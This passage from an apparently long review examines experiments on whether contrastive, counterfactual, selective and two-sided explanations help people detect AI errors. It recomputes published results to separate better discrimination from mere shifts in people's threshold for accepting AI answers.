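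Mayne and colleagues tested models released by early 2025, and newer ones may do better. A developer can check a suggested change by running the model on it in a fresh conversation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this check to ten open models and also measures whether the edits involve the words that people marked as decisive. The two results can differ, because an edit may change the model's answer but involve words no person would think relevant. Such an edit could be a useful warning to an overseer.

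### Predicting what the model will do

Yin and Neubig also tested their explanations on people. They gave ten graduate students in machine learning the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and asked which one GPT-2 had been more likely to choose. The model's choice was correct in half of the 4,000 trials.

| Explanation | All trials | GPT-2 was right | GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
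| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

The contrastive versions beat the ordinary ones by about 1.5 points, which Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. But when GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help, the students did little better than chance, whichever explanation they saw. The students also never had to judge whether the model's word was correct, so the study did not measure error detection.

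Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, explained a model's large errors. The model forecast monthly sales for the shops of Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer, and about 4% of its forecasts were badly wrong. For each of these, a program tried many other values for the five most important inputs and kept those that would have brought the forecast reasonably close to the actual sales. It then displayed a typical range of the kept values for each input. For example, one shop had spent 18,161 on advertising, and the displayed range was 8,290 to 15,322.

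The study had 75 participants, some from the company and some from the University of Amsterdam. The 44 who saw these explanations answered two questions about whether a forecast would be badly wrong and one about how to change the inputs to fix it. On average, they answered 81.1% correctly. The other 31 saw no explanations and did not answer these questions, so the score has no baseline. People who saw explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the model or supported using it.

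The program used the actual sales to calculate the ranges, so using them to predict whether a forecast will be badly wrong is different from catching errors in practice. A manager deciding whether to accept next month's forecast would not yet have the sales figures. Unusual inputs would also be a poor warning sign. All five inputs were outside their ranges for 48% of the bad forecasts and 24% of the reasonable ones. If 40 out of 1,000 forecasts were bad, using this as a warning sign would give about 19 correct warnings and 230 false ones.

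*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that people relied on an AI more when counterfactual explanations gave a range of values than when they had no explanation. Explanations that gave a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. People could rely on an AI more overall because they lowered their threshold for accepting its outputs, without getting better at finding errors.

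### Catching errors in translations

The most encouraging test of error detection comes from translation. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) used a model that scores how closely a translation matches its source. Their program pairs up phrases in the two texts, tries deleting each pair, and highlights the one whose removal most improves the score, with a preference for short phrases. It repeats this until the texts match or no deletion helps. The highlights explain the model that checks the translation, not the one that produced it, and they contrast two texts instead of two possible outputs.

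Forty people who knew English and Portuguese looked for serious errors in translations, half of them with highlights and half without. The set contained 30 sound translations, 10 with errors from an existing test collection, and 10 in which the researchers had reversed the meaning by changing a word or two, such as "benefits" to "harms". People with highlights found significantly more of the reversed meanings but not significantly more of the other errors, which often involved whole added phrases and were easier to notice even without highlights.

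Precision, the share of reported errors that were real, did not change significantly. If people had merely become more suspicious, they would also have reported errors in more good translations, and precision should have fallen. The result suggests that they got better at telling real errors from good translations, though a study this small could have missed a modest fall in precision. The checking model had also already rated the good translations as equivalent to their sources, so in ordinary use it would probably highlight more harmless differences. Some participants complained of false alarms even in this study, and others worried about missing errors in text without highlights.

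Participants could see from the highlights where to look, and could check each one by reading two short phrases. This is close to Fok and Weld's idea of an explanation that lets people verify an answer. The instructions described the highlights only as AI-generated and as indicating differences in meaning, so participants had no verdict they could simply accept.

### Counterfactuals and clinicians' overreliance

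In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth. Participants judged each video alone, then saw an AI's score and could change their minds. In one condition, a chart showed the three measurements that had most influenced the AI. In the other, they also read which values would have changed the AI's score, such as a smaller range of movement at the elbow. Each person judged eight videos per condition, and the AI was wrong about five of them.

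The paper reports that counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21%, but that figure is the net gain in correct decisions (29 out of 136), which combines two opposite effects. The table shows each effect separately, based on the number of right and wrong outputs that each group saw.

| Participants | Additional wrong outputs rejected | Additional right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
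| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Everyone | 39 of 85 (46%) | 10 of 51 (20%) |

The laypeople seem to have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The therapists' rejection rate rose by nearly the same amount for both kinds, which looks much more like a lower threshold for rejecting outputs. Their overall accuracy improved only because the AI was usually wrong. If it were right 90% of the time and the same rates held, they would catch 31 more errors in 1,000 cases but reject 257 more correct outputs. These rates are very uncertain because there were only seven therapists.

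The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the counterfactuals. They were shown in addition to the chart, so people who saw them had more to read, and took 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. These people may have looked more carefully at the video, or just lost confidence in the system. Their average trust rating fell from 74 to 45 out of 100. Both groups still did worse on the AI's mistakes after seeing its output than they had alone, though the drop was smaller with counterfactuals.

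### Shorter explanations from software agents

Some programs choose their actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences, so they can report their reasons exactly. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the foil to filter these reports. In one example, an office assistant program fetches its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that its goal was to get kitchen coffee and that Ann, who has a better machine, was out. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, the explanation keeps only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own.

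In 1,000 randomly generated programs, contrastive explanations stayed about the same length once full explanations had more than ten parts. Winikoff expected people to prefer the shorter, contrastive explanations and tested this with 104 participants, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. People significantly preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six situations and the full one in two others.

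People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who saw full ones, with median ratings out of 5 of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But people who saw no explanation gave ratings of 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, full explanations made people less sure that the system had acted correctly. Both systems always acted correctly, so more trust was appropriate. The experiment did not test whether contrastive explanations would also have raised trust in a system that was making a mistake.

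Winikoff suggests that the choice of foil explains one of the cases where people preferred the full explanation. The robot explained why it had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The filter therefore removed the fact that the pancake was ready to turn, which someone wondering why the robot didn't wait would want to know.

### When the foil is the model's runner-up

A program that has to choose a foil by itself can easily use the answer with the second-highest score. In the invented example, that answer is a clot, but the doctor is thinking of heart failure. If the screen shows "pneumonia, because of the fever" without naming the foil, she will probably read it as a comparison with heart failure. The explanation omits the shadow because the shadow doesn't separate pneumonia from a clot. She might conclude that it doesn't count against heart failure either, although it accounts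 for 1.5 points of the difference between the scores for pneumonia and heart failure. Jacovi and colleagues warn that people may perceive a different foil from the one an explanation uses, and recommend making the foil explicit.

Naming the runner-up could still help her because she had a different alternative in mind. Nobody had thought of a clot, and the narrow gap of 0.5 is a reason to investigate it. Whether this catches errors depends on how often the runner-up is correct when the first answer is wrong. A model that has misread the X-ray may score two wrong diagnoses high and the right one very low. Comparing the top two would then direct attention away from the error.

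Useful contrasts are also harder to find for language models, because the second most likely token is often just another way of continuing the same answer. If the model could have written "bacterial pneumonia" instead of "pneumonia", a contrast between "pneumonia" and "bacterial" explains only its choice of words. To find a useful alternative, the program has to group different wordings of the same diagnosis and compare whole answers.

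The simplest remedy is to let the overseer name the foil. This would answer the doctor's question about heart failure but leave the clot unmentioned. Another is to predict the foil she likely has in mind from other people's answers. A third, which Winikoff's program uses when a question states no foil, is to keep every reason that counts against at least one possible alternative. For the patient, this would drop breathlessness and keep the fever, the shadow and the ankles. The doctor would have more to read, and she would still need to see which finding counts against which diagnosis.

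## Contrasts fitted to what the overseer expects

A program that hasn't been told which alternative an overseer has in mind can try to predict it from other people's answers. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built a system that does this and tested it with 628 people. People who read its contrastive explanations learned more about the task than people who read one-sided ones, but they accepted just as many of the AI's mistakes.

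### From a predicted answer to an explanation

The task was to choose the best exercise for an invented person. One was Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys group and indoor activities. The options were aerobics, bicycling, boxing, a mix of jogging and walking, pilates, resistance training and swimming.

The first of the system's four modules, the task model, supplies the fact. It rates how well each exercise fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers derived the weights from a human movement expert's rankings of exercises for 12 other invented people. For Natalie, the model recommends pilates.

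The second module, the human model, supplies the foil. It works in the same way, but its weights come from the choices of 20 laypeople, so it predicts what an ordinary person would pick. The foil is the exercise this model ranks highest other than the expert model's choice, which makes it the wrong answer a layperson is most likely to give. For Natalie, the foil is resistance training.

The third module finds where the two exercises differ. If w is the expert model's weight for a feature and g is the rating of how well an exercise fits Natalie on that feature, the module calculates

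w × g(pilates) − w × g(resistance training)

for every feature. This is the same subtraction as in the table of scores for pneumonia, heart failure and a clot. Flexibility gives a positive number, in favour of pilates, and muscle building gives a negative one.

The fourth module, the language model GPT-4, writes the text. For Natalie, it wrote that resistance training might build more muscle but that pilates does more for flexibility. The reader therefore also learns the foil's advantages. The one-sided explanation listed the suitable intensity of pilates, its benefits for both of Natalie's goals and its indoor group setting, and mentioned no other exercise.

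The foil predicted from people's answers often differs from the expert model's second choice. Across 1,000 invented people, the two matched only 63% of the time. The prediction is rough, though. The human model correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and the 20 laypeople often disagreed with one another.

### More learning, but the same overreliance

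Participants first chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 people under one of five conditions, and finally for five more without help. One group had no AI support, and a second saw recommendations with one-sided explanations. Two groups saw contrastive explanations that presented the foil as what "many people" would choose. The foil was the predicted answer for one of these groups and was picked at random for the other. The last group made their own choice before seeing the AI's, and the explanation used their choice as the foil. If they had agreed with the AI, they saw a one-sided explanation.

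Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It was right for 10 of the 14 people, or 71.4%, while unaided participants were right about 30% of the time. The table shows how often each group was right on the final five tasks, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they accepted the AI's wrong recommendations.

| Condition | Right afterwards, without help | Wrong recommendations accepted |
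|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 0.43 | 0.59 |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with a predicted foil than from one-sided explanations, by a modest 0.35 standard deviations. The difference was larger among people high in actively open-minded thinking. The advantage of a predicted foil over a random one was not quite statistically significant. The random foils were not absurd, because a random exercise still suits most people in some way, whereas in medicine a random foil might be a disease that no doctor would consider for the patient.

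None of the contrasts significantly changed overreliance. Overall accuracy during the 14 tasks was also similar, at 58% with one-sided explanations and 56% with predicted foils. Participants would have scored 71.4% by accepting every recommendation.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how well people told right recommendations from wrong ones. Across all the groups with AI support, people were right on 56% of the 14 tasks, or about 7.8. They were right on only 14% of the four tasks where the AI was wrong, or about 0.6 tasks, so the other 7.3 or so came from the ten tasks where the AI was right. People therefore accepted about 73% of right recommendations. They accepted 57% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.4, not much better than chance (a d′ of 0).

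The AI's mistakes also made people less accurate. On the same tasks, people without AI support were right 29% of the time, twice as often as those with it. This comparison measures the harm better than the overreliance figure does. The AI's wrong recommendation was always the incorrect answer that the human model ranked highest, so many of the people who accepted it might have chosen it anyway.

### When the right answer is missing

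Buçinca and colleagues attribute the failure to the choice of foil. When the AI was right, the foil was the most likely human mistake. When the AI was wrong, it recommended that mistake, and the foil was the next most likely mistake under the human model. Participants were then comparing two wrong answers and, according to the paper, settled for the better one.

Suppose the system had wrongly recommended resistance training for Natalie and compared it with swimming. The reader would learn, correctly, that resistance training builds more muscle. The comparison would not suggest pilates. Its statements could all be true and faithful to the model's calculation, so checking each one would not reveal the error.

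People who rejected the wrong recommendation often made a different mistake. If 57% accepted it and 14% found the right answer, about 29% must have chosen another wrong exercise. The foil may have attracted some of them, since across the whole experiment, people who rejected the AI's choice were more likely to pick the foil if the explanation had named it. This happened about equally often with random and predicted foils, so merely naming an exercise seems to have made people consider it.

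In the hospital example, reasons for preferring pneumonia to heart failure cannot reveal a clot, but they should make the doctor take that possibility more seriously. Suppose she starts out thinking that the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and a clot are 40%, 40% and 20%. She then reads that the shadow is on one side only. Assume this finding is four times as likely with pneumonia as with heart failure, and as likely with a clot as with pneumonia. Bayes' rule multiplies the three chances by 4, 1 and 4 and rescales them to add up to 100%:

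| Diagnosis | Before | After | After, if she ignores the clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 40% | 57% | 80% |
| Heart failure | 40% | 14% | 20% |
| Clot | 20% | 29% | – |

The chance of a clot rises from 20% to 29% because the explanation has made one of the other two diagnoses less likely. A doctor who considers only the two diagnoses on the screen will instead feel 80% sure of pneumonia. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) includes a simple mathematical model of someone who reasons this way, giving equal probability to every answer on a displayed list and none to any other.

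Experiments on such lists show why designers might still want to restrict people's attention. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), 2,751 people sorted photographs into 16 categories using lists of possible answers. They did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could also answer "Other". *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who were free to leave the list missed a right answer on it more often than they found one it omitted.

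Those are counts of cases, so they partly depend on how often the lists omitted the right answer. They do not measure how well people notice an omission. An overseer who can answer only "pneumonia" or "heart failure" may be right more often on average, but she will miss the diagnosis whenever the patient has a blood clot.

### Longer lists of alternatives

A program can also list several alternatives, showing more when its prediction is less certain. One method, conformal prediction, uses cases with known answers to set the length of each list so that the lists contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. This rate is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the earlier ones, and only on average across cases, not for each patient.

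In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested these lists on three tasks: recognising objects photographed from odd angles, judging the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some participants saw no list, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal lists, which were longer when the model was less certain. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal lists than with lists of three, although both kinds contained the right answer about equally often.

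In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67% of the time, and the conformal list contained the right answer 92% of the time. If the list always included the first choice, it also contained the right answer in about three-quarters of the cases where the first choice was wrong. In the exercise experiment, the predicted foils were never the right answer in such cases. But participants in the emotion task never saw which answer the model preferred, so while the study shows that lists can help people choose an answer, it doesn't show that lists help people reject a wrong recommendation.

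Lists are less useful when the cases are unfamiliar to the model. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) found that accuracy fell when people saw the ten most likely labels for hard images of an unfamiliar kind. Only 20% of the lists for these images contained the right label, compared with 60% for the others. The paper suggests overreliance as a possible cause. A list of ten can look exhaustive even when it omits the answer, perhaps more so than a comparison of two.

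A longer list also gives the doctor more to compare. Three diagnoses allow three pairwise comparisons, and five allow ten. A system could explain only how its recommendation differs from each alternative, but five diagnoses would still require four comparisons, and the explanation would no longer be short.

### What a correct foil could show

Buçinca and colleagues call for a test in which the foil is better than the AI's wrong answer. The test would show whether people notice the right answer when it appears next to a wrong one that the explanation supports.

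The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gives only a hint of what happens when the foil is the right answer. In the group that chose first, some people must have picked the right exercise before seeing a wrong recommendation, since unaided participants did so 29% of the time on these tasks. For those people the foil was the right answer, and the explanation told them why the AI's choice was better. The group as a whole accepted 59% of wrong recommendations, about the same as the other groups, but that figure also includes people whose first choice was wrong. Earlier studies had found that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first, but the explanations in those studies did not address the person's own answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a direct argument against someone's choice may be persuasive enough to cancel that benefit.

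A proper test would vary the foil when the AI is wrong, using the right answer in some cases and another wrong answer in others. It would also need a group that sees the alternative named without any reasons. Otherwise, overreliance might fall only because people were shown that another answer exists, since people in the exercise experiment tended to shift towards any foil they saw.

The test should include cases where the AI is right, because the foil is then always wrong and may tempt people away from the right answer. Second opinions seem to have this drawback. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which always showing a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the opinion came from other people or from another AI. Letting people request a second opinion showed some promise of reducing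 overreliance without increasing underreliance.

Even a clear success with correct foils would need adjusting for how often real systems supply them. Suppose a correct foil lowered acceptance of wrong recommendations from 58% to 40% and a wrong foil had no effect. If the foil were correct for half of the AI's errors, overreliance would fall to

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 58% = 49%

The gain could be even smaller on the errors that matter most. If doctors and the system tend to overlook the same clots, a model of what doctors expect will not select a clot as the foil.

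### Fitting the reasons instead of the foil

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, predicted which reasons people would find relevant, rather than which answer they would give. Their AI classified film reviews as positive or negative, and an ordinary explanation highlighted the ten words that most influenced its answer. A selective explanation greyed out any of these words that people would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "movie".

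In the first study, with 118 people, some participants picked out relevant words in ten reviews or criticised the AI's highlights, and a program learned their preferences. Everyone then judged 20 other reviews. Selective explanations made people feel they understood the AI better, but did not significantly change accuracy or overreliance. The 20 reviews were the same for everyone, and most of the mistakes were on two of them.

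The second study, with 161 people, based the selection on the majority view of earlier participants, so nobody had to give their own. When each person judged a random set of reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8% and overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. On the original 20 reviews, the selection again had no significant effect. The benefit therefore depends on which reviews people judge, and the result needs to be replicated with other reviews and tasks.

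The improvement on random reviews was not just greater suspicion. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews, so the share of all its answers that people accepted is the average of H and F. That share fell from 69.0% to 63.3%, which gives the following estimates:

| Explanation | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words highlighted | 93.6% | 44.4% | 1.66 | −0.69 |
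| Irrelevant words greyed out | 95.1% | 31.5% | 2.14 | −0.59 |

People caught more errors without rejecting more right answers, so they got better at telling the two apart. Lai and colleagues think the AI's mistakes often came from words that should not have mattered. Greying out words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5% on reviews the AI had misjudged, and hardly changed it on the others. The greyed words stayed visible, so readers could also see where the AI's reasons differed from sensible ones.

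Film reviews had only two possible answers, positive and negative, so if the AI's answer was wrong, the other was right. Any word that counted against the AI's answer therefore counted in favour of the other. With three possible diagnoses, greying out weak reasons for pneumonia might make a doctor doubt the recommendation without telling her what else to consider.

Greying out an irrelevant reason, such as the portable X-ray machine, still lets the doctor see it, whereas hiding it could make a bad recommendation look sound. Lai and colleagues recognise this conflict between selection and faithfulness. They also doubt that the method would work if the people choosing the relevant reasons know little about the task.

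A system can also adapt its explanations to how much an overseer trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked laypeople to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients, and told them the right answer after each case. When a person's trust rose above 8 out of 10, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. In these cases, overreliance fell by 10–23%. The sum of overreliance and underreliance also fell, so people were not simply rejecting more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike. Showing the reasons in every case helped less.

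On the science questions, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, so some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. The method would be hard to use outside an experiment, because participants had to report their trust after every case, and programs built to infer trust from people's behaviour did so poorly.

### Whether learning helps to catch later errors

What people learned in the exercise experiment could still help an overseer find errors. Someone who has learned that resistance training does little for flexibility may later notice a bad recommendation, even if no explanation points it out. The experiment did not test this, because the final five tasks came without recommendations.

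The gain was probably too small to make much difference by itself. Suppose a person's mistakes are independent of the AI's, and the AI is right 71.4% of the time. Out of 100 cases, someone who is right 39% of the time would be right when the AI is wrong in about 11, and wrong when the AI is right in about 44. For someone who is right 47% of the time, the numbers are about 13 and 38. A person who knows only that her answer differs from the AI's would therefore still usually do better to accept the AI's. Her new knowledge helps her catch errors only if it also lets her recognise the cases where she is more reliable than the AI.

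Expertise gives some protection against accepting wrong AI answers, though an explanation may weaken it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with laypeople on decisions about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's answer, tutors accepted 66% of wrong answers and laypeople 75.5%. When the AI added only written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Written reasoning increased overreliance overall, but highlighting parts of the text did not.

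People may need to find out when the AI was wrong before they can learn to spot its errors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against the better of the two alone. When the AI gave explanations but participants weren't told the right answers, the combination did clearly worse, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better, by 0.30, though this estimate was uncertain. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

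Feedback is often slow or absent in real oversight. A doctor who treats a patient for pneumonia may never hear that it was a clot if the patient moves to another hospital. Without such corrections, most of what she learns about telling these diseases apart may come from the system's explanations. The explanations in the exercise experiment always contained true facts, and Buçinca and colleagues warn that a design that teaches well could also spread false information.

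## Arguments for and against the same answer

The contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment gave reasons only for the AI's choice, and when that choice was wrong, they compared it with another wrong one. A two-sided explanation avoids both problems because it gives reasons for and against one answer, without comparing it with another. It could mention the pneumonia patient's swollen ankles as evidence against that diagnosis even if the doctor had never thought of heart failure or a clot.

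Two experiments compared arguments for and against the same answer with one-sided explanations, all written by language models. In both experiments, people who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

### Checking claims with GPT-3.5

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to devise statements meant to fool other people. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, received the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, judged whether the claim was true, and explained why. It was right 78% of the time.

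The study had five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw the Wikipedia paragraphs. The third read the model's verdict with a one-sided explanation, and the fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth read two short texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, as in a debate where each side speaks once.

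Some of the arguments had flaws that were easy to spot. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, which has more than 13 moons. The argument against it cited proposals for future missions as proof that several spacecraft had been there, and treated Neptune's 14 known moons as a contradiction. Other pairs of arguments gave the reader no way to tell which side was right. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, the argument for it put him third, the argument against it put him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia.

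The table shows how often people judged claims correctly when the model's verdict was right and when it was wrong. The last two columns are calculated from these published averages. A judgment counts as acceptance if it matched the model's verdict.

| Shown with the claim | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
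| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.23 |

Readers of two-sided explanations did significantly better than readers of one-sided ones when the model was wrong, but significantly worse when it was right. Later papers, including *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, cite the first result as evidence that presenting both sides reduces overreliance. It did reduce overreliance, but d′ was almost the same in both groups (0.76 for two-sided explanations and 0.74 for one-sided), so nearly all of the difference was in the readers' threshold for accepting the model's answer. With 16 people per group, the comparison of d′ is uncertain by roughly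 half a unit in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss.

Two-sided explanations did not significantly outperform the Wikipedia paragraphs, whether the model was right or wrong. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs, compared with 1 minute with a one-sided explanation. Adding the one-sided explanation to the paragraphs raised the time to 2.7 minutes and did not significantly change accuracy.

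### The missing verdict

The experiment changed two things at once for the two-sided group. It added an argument against the model's verdict and hid the verdict itself.

The thresholds in the table suggest that the second change mattered. In the two groups that saw a verdict, c was −0.76 and −0.65, a strong tendency to agree with the model. In the three groups that saw none, including the two-sided group, c was between −0.15 and −0.35. Readers of two-sided explanations may have agreed with the model less often simply because they didn't know what it had concluded. The verdict always came with a one-sided explanation, so we can't tell from these results which of the two made people more accepting.

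Si and colleagues also read participants' comments on how they had decided. In 42% of cases, people went by which text was more convincing. In another 27%, they noticed that both texts supported the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes called a claim true when instructed to explain why it was false, so readers could see that it was unable to make a good case for the other side. Readers would not get this clue from a model that argues fluently for any position. The two-sided text may therefore have helped partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue the side it was assigned.

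### When greater suspicion pays

A stricter threshold can still be worth having. Let p be the share of outputs that are right. With the rates from this experiment, overall accuracy would be

one-sided: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

two-sided: 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

Two-sided explanations give the higher accuracy only when the AI is right less than 60% of the time, because 0.21(1 − p) is greater than 0.14p only if p, the AI's accuracy, is below 0.6. An AI that inaccurate is seldom worth consulting on a yes-or-no question.

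Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, though. Suppose that accepting a wrong output does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Two-sided explanations then do less harm overall if

k > ⅔ × p / (1 − p)

| AI right | Accuracy, one-sided | Accuracy, two-sided | Two-sided does less harm if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 65% | 0.7 |
| 60% | 66% | 66% | 1 |
| 78% | 76% | 69% | 2.4 |
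| 90% | 82% | 71% | 6 |
| 99% | 86% | 73% | 66 |

Treating a lung clot as pneumonia could easily do more than six times as much harm as taking a second look at a correct diagnosis, so a hospital whose system is right 90% of the time might prefer two-sided explanations. The case for them weakens as the system improves. If it is right 99% of the time, two-sided explanations would help doctors catch about two more errors in 1,000 cases but lead them to reject about 139 more correct diagnoses.

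These figures hold only if people's acceptance rates stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy, which is unlikely over a long period. A doctor who kept finding that she had been wrong to reject the AI's answers would probably start accepting more of them.

### Exam problems with the answer in view

Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations while showing participants the AI's answer. The participants, who had finished high school, judged whether answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were correct. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes and were meant to be too hard for participants to solve, but easy enough that they could follow an explanation. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment.

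Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer with either a one-sided explanation, a two-sided explanation, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer) or a summary of that trace. In the table below, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. As before, d′ and c are calculated from the published percentages.

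| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

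Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations genuinely improved discrimination, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support the word "only". Every kind of explanation improved discrimination compared with showing the answer alone, and reasoning traces led to slightly higher discrimination (0.57) than two-sided explanations did (0.54).

People who read two-sided explanations, summaries of the traces, or the full traces all accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw just the answer, though readers of the full traces accepted only 0.2 percentage points fewer wrong answers. This contradicts the paper's main argument that only readers of two-sided explanations improved on both measures.

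One-sided explanations and reasoning traces lowered people's threshold for accepting both right and wrong answers, while two-sided explanations left it about where it was with no explanation. The choice between one-sided and two-sided explanations involves much the same trade-off as in the fact-checking experiment, since people judge answers more accurately with two-sided explanations only if the AI is right less than 64% of the time. Compared with showing the answer alone, two-sided explanations helped people judge both right and wrong answers, so they would be the better choice at any level of AI accuracy if these percentages are close to the truth.

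The good result for reasoning traces is surprising, because people liked them least. In 57% of cases, they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72% for two-sided explanations and 83% for one-sided ones, which a different model had written after the fact. When people found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. More than half of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a trace that was hard to follow may have worked as a warning.

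### What false trust leaves out

False trust matters to anyone who has to act on answers that an overseer has approved. If H is the share of right answers accepted, F the share of wrong ones accepted and p the AI's accuracy, then

false trust = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Hp]

The AI in this experiment was right half the time (p = 0.5), so the formula reduces to F / (F + H). For two-sided explanations, that is 0.469 / 1.146, or 40.9%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, false trust would be 7.1% with two-sided explanations and 8.0% with one-sided ones, so the gap would shrink from three percentage points to less than one.

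False trust leaves out right answers that people reject, so it can fall when people become stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If readers of reasoning traces kept their d′ of 0.57 but accepted only 67.7% of right answers, as readers of two-sided explanations did, they would accept about 45% of wrong answers. Their false trust would then be about 40%, slightly below the lowest figure in the table.

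### How much of the difference could be chance

Each percentage of right or wrong answers accepted is based on about 100 judgments, so the difference between any two d′ values in the table is uncertain by about ±0.5, even if the judgments are independent. The experiment was too small to distinguish a d′ of 0.44 from one of 0.54. Researchers would need more than 1,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

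A statistical model in an appendix to the paper allows for differences between people and between problems. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). The odds of judging an answer correctly were 0.72 times as high for people who saw the answer alone as for people who saw two-sided explanations (p = 0.032). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between two-sided explanations and any other type of explanation (p = 0.933 for reasoning traces). No group differed significantly from the two-sided group in how many right answers it accepted.

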